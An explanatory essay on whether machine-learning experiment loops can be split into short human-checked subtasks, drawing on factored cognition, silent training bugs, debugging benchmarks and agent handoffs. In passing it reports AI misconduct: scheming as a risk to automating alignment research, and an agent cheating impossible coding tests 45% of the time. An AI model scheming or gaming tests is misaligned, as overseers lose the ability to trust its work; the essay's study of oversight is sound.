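# Whether debugging and iterating on machine-learning experiments can be split into short human-checked subtasks

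## The experiment loop and the proposal to split it

Machine-learning researchers can seldom predict what a change to a model or its training data will do, so they make the change, train the model, measure the result and decide what to try next. This repeated cycle is called the experiment loop. AI agents, which are models that take many actions in sequence (editing files, launching runs, reading logs) to reach a goal, now do much of this work, and researchers disagree about how closely people need to supervise them. Some would split the loop into short pieces and have a person check each piece before the next begins. Others expect the work to need an agent that runs alone for hours or days and returns a finished result.

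### One turn of the loop

Suppose a small team wants a language model to stop agreeing with users who are wrong, a fault known as sycophancy. The team hypothesizes that adding 2,000 training examples in which an assistant politely corrects a mistaken user will make the model agree with false statements less often, without making it worse at answering ordinary questions.

The team fine-tunes a small model that already has general training, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. During a training run, software feeds the examples through the model in batches, computes a loss (a number that grows as the model's predictions get worse) and adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to reduce the loss. It repeats this thousands of times.

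One score means little by itself, so the team needs a baseline to compare it with. Here the baseline is the same model fine-tuned in the same way but without the new examples. The team also needs a metric, such as the percentage of false user statements that the model accepts. Finally, it needs validation data, which are questions kept out of training, because a model can do well on examples it has memorised without learning anything that carries over to new questions.

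Suppose the baseline accepts 42% of the false statements and the model trained with the new data accepts 31%. Some of that difference may come from the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. Repeating both runs with two more seeds gives 42, 38 and 43% for the baseline, and 31, 39 and 29% for the new model. The spread between such repeats is called the run-to-run variance. The averages are 41% and 33%, and the gap of 8 points is a little over twice its standard error of about 3.4. With only three runs per model, this result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

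Then accuracy on ordinary questions turns out to have dropped from 71% to 66%. The new examples may have taught the model to contradict everybody. Each adjustment to the weights may have been too large, in which case any extra data would have done the same damage. Or a script may have formatted the new examples differently from the old ones, in which case the hypothesis hasn't had a fair test. Each explanation calls for a different next run, so nobody could have planned that run before seeing the drop in accuracy. This is called serial dependence, which means that a step can't be specified until the result of an earlier one is known.

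### Why the question matters for AI safety

If short, human-checked steps are enough, laboratories could automate this kind of research without trusting an agent to work alone for days. Otherwise, they have to choose between slower research and letting agents work unsupervised for longer.

The choice is sharpest in alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. Carlsmith's April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* raises the worry that AI labour may soon make AI systems more capable very quickly, and that there may not be time to make them safe if that work still waits on "slow, scarce humans". Carlsmith therefore aims for an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the top human experts.

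Carlsmith thinks that whether people can succeed depends a good deal on how well they can judge the work, which varies by field. In some fields, people mainly check whether a number went up. In what the essay calls normal science, they also ask whether an experiment was well designed, how to interpret it and what to try next. These questions are fuzzier, though physics and biology have a good record. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the far future, nobody sees the answer in time, so people can only think and argue.

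Carlsmith counts much alignment research as normal science, and considers it unusually well equipped because researchers can inspect a model's internals as well as its behaviour, and experiments run at computer speed. These advantages are grounds for optimism about automating the empirical part. Success would also help with the conceptual part, since automated researchers could test methods for judging conceptual work. For instance, they could check whether a debate between two AIs leads a judge to an answer that the experimenters know but the judge doesn't.

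The danger for the plan is scheming, in which an AI covertly works towards goals of its own. Carlsmith thinks scheming requires an agent that understands its situation, makes plans and has long-term goals, and suggests that a research AI might not need all of that. A field can have a distant aim while each system in it performs "more limited tasks aimed at shorter-term targets". The most ambitious safety case for short subtasks is that limiting the tasks would help researchers avoid needing this dangerous kind of agent.

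Even if an agent isn't scheming, its users have reason to check its work before it's finished. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, that training on human approval leaves an agent with mostly the errors that human reviewers miss. They also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7, given impossible coding tasks, tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default.

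### What a piece must be like

A subtask is a piece of work with a stated input, a stated output and an end point. For the plan to work, each subtask must be short, self-contained and quicker to check than to do, and the pieces must fit back together.

"Short" refers to the worker's time, not the machine's. A training run may take twelve hours but involve only five minutes of work at each end. The important measure is how many decisions the agent makes before someone checks its work.

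A subtask is self-contained if someone can do it without knowing the rest of the project. One example is "Count the answers in this file that accept the false statement", provided the worker is told what counts as accepting it. "Find out why accuracy fell" is not self-contained, at least in that form, because the worker would have to know what the team changed, what it tried last week and how large a drop is normal.

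The condition on checking comes down to arithmetic. Say a person spends s minutes specifying each subtask and c minutes checking it, and would need T minutes to do the whole project alone. With n subtasks, splitting saves that person time only if

(s₁ + c₁) + (s₂ + c₂) + … + (sₙ + cₙ) < T.

An evaluation script that takes two hours to write may take fifteen minutes to read and try on twenty answers that a person has scored by hand. A claim that one learning rate (the size of the weight adjustments) beats all the others can't be checked so quickly, because the real check is to run the others. The inequality only compares times, so a quick check that misses the mistake still satisfies it.

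Combining subtasks can fail even when each one is done correctly. One worker writes a correct training script and another a correct evaluation script, but they format the conversation differently, so the evaluation scores the model on a format it never saw in training. Bowkis and colleagues describe the same problem with whole papers. Ten papers might each give evidence that a new model is not scheming, but all rely on one assumption about how such models work. As an illustration with invented numbers, if each paper had an independent 30% chance of being misleading, all ten would be misleading about six times in a million. If the shared assumption has a 10% chance of being false, and its failure would make all ten misleading, that probability is at least 10%.

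### The factored cognition hypothesis

The strictest version of the proposal comes from Ought, a non-profit research organisation, and from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who sat on its board. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes the idea as breaking sophisticated reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks". The hypothesis is that complex thinking in general can be done this way, by splitting a problem into parts and splitting those parts again until each is small enough for a worker who knows nothing about the whole problem.

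*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes iterated amplification, a training method based on splitting hard questions into subquestions. A human expert receives a question that is too hard to answer directly. The expert poses subquestions one at a time, and copies of an AI model answer them. After a fixed number of rounds, the expert combines the answers into an answer to the original question. The model then learns to predict the answers that the expert and the copies produce together. This makes the model a better helper, so the combined system can take on harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

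They tried this on five toy problems. In one of them, X sees a shuffling rule σ on up to 64 items and has to say where item x ends up after many applications of the rule. The question of where eight applications take x splits exactly into two questions, where four applications take x (call the answer y) and where four applications take y. The second question can't be asked until the first is answered, but each makes sense on its own. Serial dependence therefore prevents writing all the subtasks in advance, but doesn't by itself prevent splitting the task.

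The paper's experiment was one pass through the loop described above. It compared amplification with a baseline of ordinary supervised learning from correct answers, using a held-out test set for the scores. Amplification learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, using about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while the baseline needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written algorithm took the place of the human expert, and Christiano and colleagues state that the results do not show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

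They also deliberately set a low standard for success. The method only has to produce a signal for training X, so the helpers need to improve the answer only a little. It is enough if ten copies together do 10% better than one, and the trained model can then drop the decomposition and solve the problem in some other way. Christiano and colleagues say that solving the parts of an interesting problem independently can be much less efficient than considering it whole. A laboratory with a deadline for its experiments can't accept that inefficiency so easily.

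### Isolated workers, fixed checkpoints and steering

In factored cognition, each worker, human or AI, is isolated and sees only one piece of the project. The project as a whole exists only in how the pieces fit together. All four conditions apply fully, especially self-containment.

Much of what people now call breaking research into steps leaves the whole experiment to one agent, which stops at checkpoints until a person approves, corrects or ends the work. The checkpoints might come after the plan, after the data and after a small trial run (Meta has a system with checkpoints between stages). The agent remembers the entire experiment, so each piece has to make sense to the person approving it but not to a stranger.

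Alternatively, the agent may work without fixed stops while a person follows along and redirects it whenever something looks wrong. Such an unscheduled correction counts as an intervention. Carlsmith sketches such an arrangement, in which people evaluate automated research as it comes out and step in only when they find a problem, so that they don't delay the research when things go well. This depends on people noticing problems, and a footnote adds that they must do so before it is too late.

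Evidence about one of these arrangements may not apply to the others. In a relay experiment that Ought ran, programmers who passed unfinished code to a stranger every ten minutes were less efficient than one person working alone. That result is relevant to isolated workers, but barely relevant to an agent with a full record of the project and three scheduled stops. Similarly, if an agent does excellent work under a watchful researcher, this doesn't show that the work could have been split up, because the researcher had the whole project in mind. The safety argument that limited tasks might not require long-term planners also applies mainly to isolated workers, since an agent that pauses for approval still sees the entire project and can plan past the pause.

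### What each side claims about empirical research

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) makes the general argument for decomposition. It contrasts supervising outcomes, where only the result's score counts, with supervising process, where people trust a result because they understand the steps behind it. It argues that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. The central problem is then to reduce long tasks to "independently meaningful short-horizon tasks". This can be done in advance or during the work, since deciding how to split a task can also be a subtask. Ought gives the example of a recipe for reviewing medical studies: clarify the question, search, screen each study, discard the weak ones, and summarise. Even this recipe contains a loop, because if no study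 survives the screening, the reviewer relaxes the question and searches again.

Ought expects process supervision to have two benefits. It can work where outcomes arrive too late to learn from, and it gives an AI no outcome measure to game. Ought lists alignment research among the tasks that need this kind of help. Christiano and colleagues include "advancing the scientific frontier" among the tasks too large for one person to judge, and are encouraged that human organisations often outperform individuals. They argue that copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than employees because there would be no office politics and no objections to working one after another.

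Ought concedes that a system could almost always do better by any single metric if its builders optimised all the parts together for the final score. It also acknowledges that in computer vision and language processing, systems built that way beat more structured ones. Its examples of outcome-based optimisation include automated searches for model designs with low validation loss, which is a fair description of many experiment loops.

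Experiments have since supported the case for letting agents run the whole loop. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, each working on one known fault at a time, such as deception or sycophancy. The agents' best methods outperformed the ideas of 28 people, who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and up to eight hours each to develop an idea. Starting the agents from human-written ideas didn't improve their performance, and the researchers infer that current agents might not need guidance from experienced people. However, the people, unlike the agents, couldn't revise their ideas in light of results. People also still specified the benchmarks in advance, and these benchmarks, rather than a reviewer's opinion, determined whether a fix worked.

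Carlsmith is drawn to limited tasks as a guard against scheming but has doubts about how far decomposition can extend human judgment. A huge team of untrained online workers probably couldn't evaluate a new piece of string theory, however finely the job was divided, and a paper is often hard to judge one paragraph at a time.

Bowkis and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the tasks themselves. Experts can verify and agree on success in crisp tasks, and their example is writing the code for an experiment. Reasonable experts differ on fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a result implies. They think splitting a fuzzy task is still worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they call it an open question how far this holds in alignment research. Some tasks are less crisp than they look. An agent told to probe a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look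 for, what setting to place the model in, how to interpret what it does and how to present the findings, and each choice affects what the experiment can show.

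## Finding the cause of a failed run

The team whose model fell from 71% to 66% on ordinary questions has to work out which of three explanations is right. Debugging starts from a symptom like this one. The team lists possible causes, looks for a test whose result depends on which cause is right, rules out causes based on the result, and adds any new ones the result suggests. It then repeats these steps with the updated list.

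The team can start with the quickest test, which is to print an old training example and a new one exactly as the model receives them. This takes a couple of minutes and shows whether the two formats differ. Next, the team can give the model true statements. If it has learned to contradict everybody, it will reject many of them. Testing the remaining explanation, that the weight adjustments were too large, takes another training run, with 2,000 more examples of the old kind in place of the polite corrections. If accuracy drops just as far, the corrections did not cause the drop.

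Suppose the first three tests reveal no problem: the formats match, the model accepts true statements, and the extra old examples do no harm. Somebody then reads the model's wrong answers and notices that many start out right but run on until they hit the length limit. This suggests that the marker that ends each reply, though present in the new examples, may be missing from the part of the text that the model learns to produce. The first three tests could have run at the same time, but the test for this fourth cause had to wait until somebody read the answers.

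### Faults that raise no error message

Ordinary software often crashes when something is wrong, but training code often keeps running. Training lowers the loss on whatever data it gets, using whatever weights it can adjust. If half the labels are wrong, or half the weights never change, the loss usually still falls and the curve looks normal. Faults like these are called silent failures because they raise no error message and show up only as a worse or misleading result.

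For *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019), Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues read 1,059 bug fixes and discussions from the programming sites GitHub and Stack Overflow, and interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners. They identified 92 types of fault in five groups: the model's structure, the shape and format of its inputs, the training process, the use of graphics processors (GPUs), and calls to the software library. One interviewee had loaded data with its dimensions in the wrong order and could not explain why the program still ran.

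The written material and the interviews differed in which faults came up most. The most common fault in the written material was an array of the wrong shape, which tends to stop a program with an error. It came up 21 times there and five times in the interviews. Interviewees more often mentioned unsuitable network structures (15 mentions, against one in the written material) and too little training data (14 against none). Humbatova and colleagues think that people seldom post training problems online because a post can't usually solve them. Without the interviews, they would have missed 27 of the 92 types of fault. A list of candidate causes drawn from public bug reports will probably leave out some common ones.

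The cause of a silent failure can also lie outside the researcher's own code. In *Training with Confidence*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 88 silent training errors whose causes developers had eventually found. User code caused 32% of them and the training framework another 32%. Most of the others came from mathematical routines, hardware and compilers.

BLOOM-176B, a language model, was trained on 384 GPUs for three and a half months. Several GPUs each held a copy of certain small layers, and the copies should have stayed identical. A bug applied gradient clipping, which caps the size of each weight adjustment, to these layers on the first GPU only, so the copies slowly diverged. Loss and accuracy looked normal. The developers noticed the problem after ten days, while investigating a different error, and then spent nine more days merging the weights and limiting the damage.

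Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck, a tool that learns rules from well-made example programs, such as the rule that copies of a layer stay equal, and tests them during training runs. It flagged 18 of 20 reproduced errors within a single training step. Existing methods caught two, according to the University of Michigan's *Improving AI models* (2025). But TrainCheck is designed to detect code that doesn't do what it should. It doesn't cover poor choices, such as an unsuitable learning rate, and two of the team's three original explanations involved such choices.

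Amazon's engineers have found the same pattern in newer models. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a coding agent tests training software before a team commits to a long run. Across three training frameworks and five models, the engineers found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. At least 16 of the silent ones were in runs that had passed a check on whether the whole run trained stably. In one case, software loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with some of its weight matrices transposed (rows swapped with columns). The matrices were square, so their shapes still matched. Training began at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss fell and the run passed. The engineers also found that one framework left the token that ends a reply out of what GLM-5.3-Flash learned from, which is the fault the sycophancy team came to suspect.

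*torchtest2* (2026) presents a tool that tests a model before training starts. It could not detect 15 of the 18 silent errors in TrainCheck's published collection, which were in the training loop, the data loading, the communication between GPUs or the framework. Such errors make it hard to check each component separately, because someone given only the model's code could check it perfectly and still not find the bug.

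### Sixteen causes in four runs

Some debugging tests don't have to wait for one another, so serial dependence doesn't always prevent a team from splitting up the work. Suppose the team has 16 candidate causes and a known-good replacement for each, such as last month's data loader or the default learning rate. Suppose also that exactly one of the 16 is at fault and that a run is either clearly healthy or clearly broken. The team numbers the causes from 0 to 15 in four-digit binary. Run 1 uses the replacements for every cause whose first digit is 1, run 2 for every cause whose second digit is 1, and runs 3 and 4 do the same for the third and fourth digits.

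| Run | Causes it replaces | Result if cause 11 (binary 1011) is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 to 15 | healthy |
| 2 | 4 to 7 and 12 to 15 | broken |
| 3 | 2, 3, 6, 7, 10, 11, 14, 15 | healthy |
| 4 | all the odd numbers | healthy |

Writing 1 for each healthy run and 0 for each broken one gives 1011, which is the faulty cause's number in binary. No run depends on the result of another, so four people could launch all four at once without coordinating. Replacing half the remaining suspects in each run also takes four runs, but it takes longer because each run has to wait for the previous result. Four yes-or-no results can distinguish at most 16 possibilities, so neither method can handle more than 16 suspects in four runs.

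The scheme depends heavily on its assumptions. If the real cause isn't on the list, all four runs stay broken, the results read 0000, and the team blames cause 0. A fifth run that replaces all 16 at once would expose the mistake but wouldn't identify the cause. Somebody would have to go back to the outputs to work that out, as happened with the replies that never stopped.

Two faults are worse, because a run is then healthy only if it replaces both. If causes 11 (1011) and 6 (0110) are both at fault, only run 3 replaces the pair, so the results read 0010 and point to cause 2, which is not at fault. Replacing cause 2 alone would reveal the mistake, because the run would still fail. The team could allow for two faults in advance, but one or two faults among 16 causes make 136 possibilities, and telling them apart takes at least eight yes-or-no results. If the first fault crashes the program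 before it reaches the second, the second shows no symptom until somebody repairs the first.

The scheme also relies on being able to replace one component without changing how the others work, which isn't possible when components are entangled. Tests sometimes have to run one after another because lists are incomplete and faults can hide or mimic each other. Once a team has a good list, it can often hand out the tests in parallel.

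### When the results are noisy

The four-run scheme also requires a clear result from every run, which run-to-run variance can prevent. Wen and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Pham and colleagues in which identical training runs differed in accuracy by up to 2.9 percentage points even with the random seeds fixed. Variation of that size could account for part of the team's five-point drop.

How many repeats would settle it? Researchers commonly accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference, and want an 80% chance of noticing a difference that does exist. If σ is the standard deviation between repeated runs and δ is the difference to detect, the number of runs needed in each arm of the comparison is roughly

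n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. If the standard deviation between repeats is 5 points and the team wants to confirm a five-point drop, n is 15.7, so it needs about 16 runs with the new data and 16 without, or 32 in total. If the standard deviation is only 2 points, about four runs with the new data and four without are enough. This is slightly more than the formula gives because the team has to estimate σ from so few runs. For the same σ, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs.

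With 16 possible causes and a fault that worsens the result by one standard deviation, the team therefore needs 16 repeats of each of the four runs and 16 of the original broken setup, or 80 runs in all. Even that isn't very reliable. If the fault is cause 15, which is 1111 in binary, the team has to detect an improvement in all four comparisons. With an 80% chance of detecting each improvement, and treating the comparisons as independent, the team detects all four only about 41% of the time.

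Repeating a run is easy to delegate. The harder part comes after an unclear result, when somebody has to decide whether to repeat the test, find a sharper one or drop the hypothesis, and that decision can't be written down beforehand. AI agents have trouble with noise too. In *TraceBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can identify the cause of a change in simulated measurements over time, performance generally fell as the noise increased. (The simulations have nothing to do with training models.)

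It is often best to measure something other than final accuracy, which varies from run to run. Jiang and colleagues first expected that rules for training would have to involve probabilities, but then concluded that much of the apparent randomness came from checking at too high a level. A lower-level check, such as whether two copies of a layer match, has a yes-or-no answer.

Wen and colleagues use the same idea for a quantity that does vary a little. They train for one step and compare the gradients, the numbers that determine the weight adjustments, with those from a trusted implementation. A component fails the check if its error is more than four times the normal variation. In the tests they examined, the error was at most 3.44 times the normal variation for sound setups and at least 4.35 times for defective ones. The gap is narrow, but one training step takes far less compute than 32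 full runs. *TTrace* (2025) describes a similar comparison for training spread over many GPUs. It detected all 11 known silent bugs that its developers reproduced, as well as three new ones.

These checks make very good subtasks because each comes with a rule for judging the answer. But they need a trusted reference, and many research questions don't have one. For example, the team can't use a reference implementation to check whether 2,000 polite corrections ought to make a model contradict people who are right.

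### The cost of waiting for a reviewer

If four tests must run one after another and each is a six-hour training run, an agent working alone finishes in 24 hours. If a person takes two hours to get to each result and approve the next step, the total is 4 × (6 + 2) = 32 hours. Many teams would accept taking a third longer in return for four chances to catch a mistake.

Waiting for review matters much more when each test takes five minutes. The agent needs 20 minutes alone, but with a two-hour wait after each test it needs eight hours and 20 minutes, or 25 times as long. The person does the same amount of reviewing as with longer tests.

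Much debugging consists of short tests like these, even when the failed job was very large. Wen and colleagues describe a run of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on eight machines with eight GPUs each, that ran out of memory during its first training step. The logs showed that each GPU in the last stage had tried to allocate hundreds of gigabytes at once, more than twice its free memory, but did not identify the operation responsible. An allocation that large suggested an operation whose memory use grows faster than the length of the training text.

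A check with long texts reproduced the error on one machine in about three minutes, which ruled out communication between machines as the cause. Reading the code identified an operation as the likely cause, and a small run on an ordinary processor confirmed how it used memory. The resulting formula for memory use matched all 16 logged memory requests exactly. Locating the cause took one check of about half an hour on a single machine.

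At each stage the agent chooses the cheapest test that could disprove its current hypothesis. A person approves the agent's plan at the start, decides on critical changes such as a rerun outside that plan, takes over when a single job can't test any of the remaining hypotheses, and confirms each problem before it goes to another team. The agent has no scheduled stop after each three-minute check. These checkpoints seem sensibly placed given the arithmetic, although Wen and colleagues didn't compare them with any other arrangement and say they are moving towards full automation.

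For comparison, they cite a study of another production platform where diagnosing an escalated training failure took 34.7 hours on average. Some of those failures were no doubt harder to diagnose than a memory error, but a few two-hour waits matter much less when diagnosis takes that long.

Batching the tests also saves time. If the four six-hour runs follow a plan like the binary one, the team can run them side by side and review them once at the end, getting an answer after eight hours instead of 32. This takes more thought at the start, because the team needs the list of causes before it launches any runs.

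### A crowd of strangers looks for bugs

In *Exploring Microtask Crowdsourcing as a Means of Fault Localization*, Adriano and van der Hoek (2016) tested how well isolated workers could debug ordinary software. They used eight real bugs from open-source Java projects, each within a single method (a named block of code) of 7 to 78 lines.

A program then generated 129 questions by filling in four templates for every loop, conditional, method call and variable. A typical question was whether the conditional between two given lines might be related to the failure. Each question went to 20 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, who answered yes, no or "I don't know". They could see the failed test, the error message, the whole method and the code connected to it.

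The crowd located all eight faults, although its members had never seen the projects. The two questions with the most yes votes for each bug covered all ten faulty lines, along with 33 correct ones. The best filter, which removed questions about conditionals longer than three lines, cut the correct lines to 24, so a programmer would have had to read only 34 of the 211 lines.

The figure of 24 extra lines is a best case, because Adriano and van der Hoek chose the voting threshold and the filters after the fact, when they knew where the bugs were. The crowd's verdict took 77.5 hours to settle on all eight bugs. The smallest group of workers that could have found them would have cost about $120 per bug, which they equate to three hours of a professional programmer's time. They doubt that this is worth paying for simple bugs.

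The longer the method, the larger the share of workers who quit because the task was too difficult (rank correlation 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect match). Each question concerned only a small piece of the method, but workers apparently had to understand the rest to judge that piece, so the questions were not fully self-contained.

The experiment also began at a point that a machine-learning team may take days to reach. A failing test already reproduced the bug on demand, and somebody had narrowed the search to one method. Adriano and van der Hoek point out that new debugging microtasks normally arise from the results of earlier ones, but they could write all their questions in advance because they knew the fault was somewhere in the code they were asking about.

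### AI agents debugging training code

AI agents can take in far more of a project than a Mechanical Turk worker can, and they are now good at finding a single fault. In *BuggyMLE*, a Google study by Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026), an AI agent planted bugs in 22 working machine-learning projects, and other agents tried to repair them. The repairing agents could run any command and edit any file, but they had no description of the bugs and no clean copy to compare against.

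A full repair had to bring the score back to at least 99% of its original level and fix every planted bug. An AI judge with a list of the bugs checked each one. These are the results for Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent overall:

| Bugs per project | Projects fully repaired | Average share of the original score recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 32% | 88% |
| 10 | 14% | 92% |
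| 23 to 60 | 9% | 78% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 did better with ten bugs, fully repairing 32% of the projects. Each level had only 22 projects, so the difference is four projects.

The drop in Opus's success rate from one bug to five is steeper than it would be if the bugs were independent. If Opus had a separate 95% chance of fixing each of the five bugs, as in the one-bug task, it would have fully repaired nearly 80% of the projects. One likely reason for the gap is that an agent uses the score to judge its progress, and the score can recover before the last bug is fixed. With ten bugs, Opus restored the score on most projects but often left individual bugs in place.

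Silent bugs were harder for every model that Wu and colleagues examined bug by bug. The agents could see a validation score while they worked but were graded on separate test data. In one project, a label-numbering mistake left the validation score at 0.953 while the test score fell to 0.017. An agent that looked only at the validation score had no reason to keep searching. The most realistic bugs also had the lowest repair rates. These were mostly poor choices that look plausible to someone reading the code, such as throwing away too many negative examples.

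Wu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on other bug-filled projects that grew gradually harder. The share of projects it fully repaired rose from 14% to 73% for those with one bug, and from zero to 18% for those with ten. On one five-bug project, the trained agent fixed four of the bugs together and diagnosed the fifth from a validation score no better than guessing. The 16-cause example suggests roughly the same mixture, in which some faults can be handled in a batch and others need somebody to interpret a result.

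Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. *Ekka* (2026) describes an automated system that diagnoses silent errors in the software that runs finished models. It costs about $30 per case, a quarter of what the Java crowd would have cost per bug, although the two kinds of bug aren't really comparable.

The Google test was easier than research in one respect. Wu and colleagues chose projects that ran quickly and gave stable scores, and each set of planted bugs had to crash the program or worsen the score by more than three standard deviations of run-to-run variation (or by 10% where they hadn't measured that variation). So no bug in the one-bug projects was as faint as the one-standard-deviation effect that takes 32 runs to confirm, and the 95% success rate applies to faults that are obvious once someone measures the right thing.

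The agents also worked without human checkpoints, so the results can't show whether stopping for review would have helped. But a reviewer who approved repairs by looking at the score would have passed many of the ten-bug projects that Opus left unfinished. Wu and colleagues could identify these projects because they had a list of the planted bugs, which a team with a real failed run wouldn't have.

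## Passing context from one short session to the next

Suppose the researcher who noticed that the sycophancy model's answers are too long is away the next day. A colleague takes over and finds the code, the data and a folder of results. In a handoff like this, unfinished work passes to a person or agent who didn't do the earlier part. Splitting the experiment loop into short sessions creates many handoffs, unless the same worker returns each time and remembers everything.

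The colleague needs to know what the team has already tried, such as comparing the formats and testing the model on true statements. They also need to know which results to trust, because a baseline score from a run with the wrong validation file looks like any other number in the folder. Finally, they need to know the quirks of the data and of the cluster, the group of machines that runs the training jobs. For example, somebody may have left 200 duplicate examples in the data on purpose, or one machine may crash on long texts.

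The reasons for dropping an option are especially easy to lose. Suppose the team gave up on a smaller learning rate. The colleague should leave it alone if three runs showed no benefit, but the idea is still worth testing if the only run crashed and nobody restarted it. The folder may look much the same in both cases.

### What nobody wrote down

Tacit context is knowledge that affects the work but that nobody has written down. Often it would be easy to write down, as with the duplicates, which anyone on the team could explain in a sentence. Other knowledge is hard to put into words, such as an experienced researcher's sense that a loss curve looks slightly wrong. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell, and the sociologist Harry Collins later classified tacit knowledge by why it stays tacit.

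In *What Papers Don't Tell You*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply Collins's categories to machine-learning papers. Authors leave out relational knowledge because they assume readers know the earlier work. Somatic knowledge comes from a practitioner's experience and intuition. Collective knowledge lies in a research community's habits, such as its usual ways of preparing data. Their system, PaperRepro, looks for these in the code of related papers, the results of running its own code, and patterns across many implementations. On 40 recent papers, its results differed from those of the official code by about 10% on average.

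PaperRepro did worst without feedback from running its code. The average difference rose from about 10% to about 50% in both research areas where Li and colleagues tested this. Code that doesn't run counts as a 100% difference, so part of the rise probably comes from ordinary crashes. Even so, a newcomer can apparently recover a good deal of missing context by running code, given enough compute and a known result to compare with.

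More of this knowledge can be written down than the categories suggest. Li and colleagues count a training schedule as somatic if an agent can discover it only by running the code, but whoever chose the schedule could have written it down in one line. PaperRepro turned collective habits into written rules, and these rules helped other language models too.

### Ten minutes each

Ought ran its relay experiment between September and November 2018 to see what happens when every session is short and every worker is new to the problem. It recruited 103 programmers to work on problems from Project Euler, a website whose puzzles require both mathematical insight and a working program. One simple puzzle is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers.

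The first player received only the problem. Each player had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor, and then someone who had seen none of this work took over. The chain ended when a player found the correct answer, which the website could confirm. Players could read the original problem and everything earlier players had written, so they had more context than strict factored cognition would allow.

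The players spent 48 hours in total on 40 problems and solved four. On a problem called Prize Strings, they quickly built on one another's code and got the right answer. The longest chain, on Pandigital Step Numbers, had 41 players and took nearly seven hours of work. One line of its code handled the first digit of a number wrongly, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. Ought thinks this bug probably contributed to the chain's failure. The problem was large and complex, and each player had only ten minutes, which left little time to find a bug in someone else's program.

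The players adapted by labelling notes with brackets and strikethroughs to show others what to skip, and some spent their turns tidying the document and listing next steps. One participant recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step, and in a few cases needing all ten minutes to read them. The same participant made the most progress when somebody had left a clear next step. For example, one problem needed a fast test for prime numbers, which a player could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest. Finding a bug, however, often required understanding both the problem and the code.

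A little arithmetic shows why reading time matters so much in short sessions. If a session lasts L minutes and the worker spends r of them catching up, only L − r minutes go to new work. A job that needs W minutes of new work then takes about

W × L / (L − r)

minutes in total. With ten-minute sessions and five minutes of reading, ten hours of new work takes 20 hours. With eight minutes of reading it takes 50 hours, and with ten it never finishes. If the sessions last an hour, eight minutes of reading brings the total to only about eleven and a half hours. The reading time may also grow as the notes pile up.

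The experiment doesn't show how much worse a relay is than working alone, because Ought didn't run a rigorous comparison. Ought estimated that a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relays averaged 72 minutes per problem, so many of them may have stopped too early, and only 25 of the 40 had more than five players. The players had no practice at dividing up problems, and most worked on only a few. Ought concluded that, on problems like these, a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person working alone.

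### Records that agents can keep

A relay player has to type notes by hand during their limited time. An agent's harness, the software that gives the model its tools and memory, can log every command and result automatically, and the next agent can read a long log far faster than a person could. These differences are a strong objection to applying the relay result to agents, and *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) tested that objection on software repairs.

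They interrupted an agent, built on the open model Qwen3.6-27B, at 181 points in 75 repairs, such as just after its first edit or its first test result. A second agent then continued from the same files. It received either no other information, the full log, a free-form summary, or structured notes with fixed fields for things like changed files, test results and remaining doubts. These are the results when the second agent used the same model:

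| What the second agent received | Median length of its first prompt, in characters | Median number of actions and tool outputs | Repairs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 7,200 | 99 | 46.4% |
| Files and full log | 87,000 | 41 | 52.5% |
| Files and summary | 9,800 | 53 | 51.4% |
| Files and structured notes | 10,000 | 55 | 50.8% |

The records roughly halved the work but had a much smaller effect on success. The gain in repairs solved with the summary or the structured notes was small enough to be chance, though another model, Devstral, gained 9 to 15 percentage points depending on the record. In 61 of the 181 cases, the first agent had already fixed the problem, so the second only had to avoid breaking the repair. In the 110 cases that still needed finishing, agents given only the files succeeded 14 to 24% of the time, depending on the model. With the most helpful record, they succeeded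 only 24 to 28% of the time, so good records can't make up for an agent that isn't able to do the work.

The lack of a record set agents back most when the handoff came after a failed test and an attempted fix. The next agent couldn't tell from the files alone what the first had tested or why it had changed the code. Debugging a training run reaches this point many times, and rediscovering a result may mean repeating hours of training, so records could matter more for experiments than for these repairs.

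Notes can also mislead. On unfinished repairs, agents built on Gemma did slightly worse with notes than with files alone. KC and Budathoki warn that short notes may leave out crucial evidence and that the next agent may trust them too much. They told their agents to treat the notes as historical evidence and check them against the files.

### AiScientist's shared files

*Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to machine-learning experiments. Its system, AiScientist, has a coordinating agent that assigns work to specialist agents, which read the research brief, rank the tasks, write the code and run the experiments. A specialist works for a while and then stops. A later one starts with an index of shared files and opens the ones it needs.

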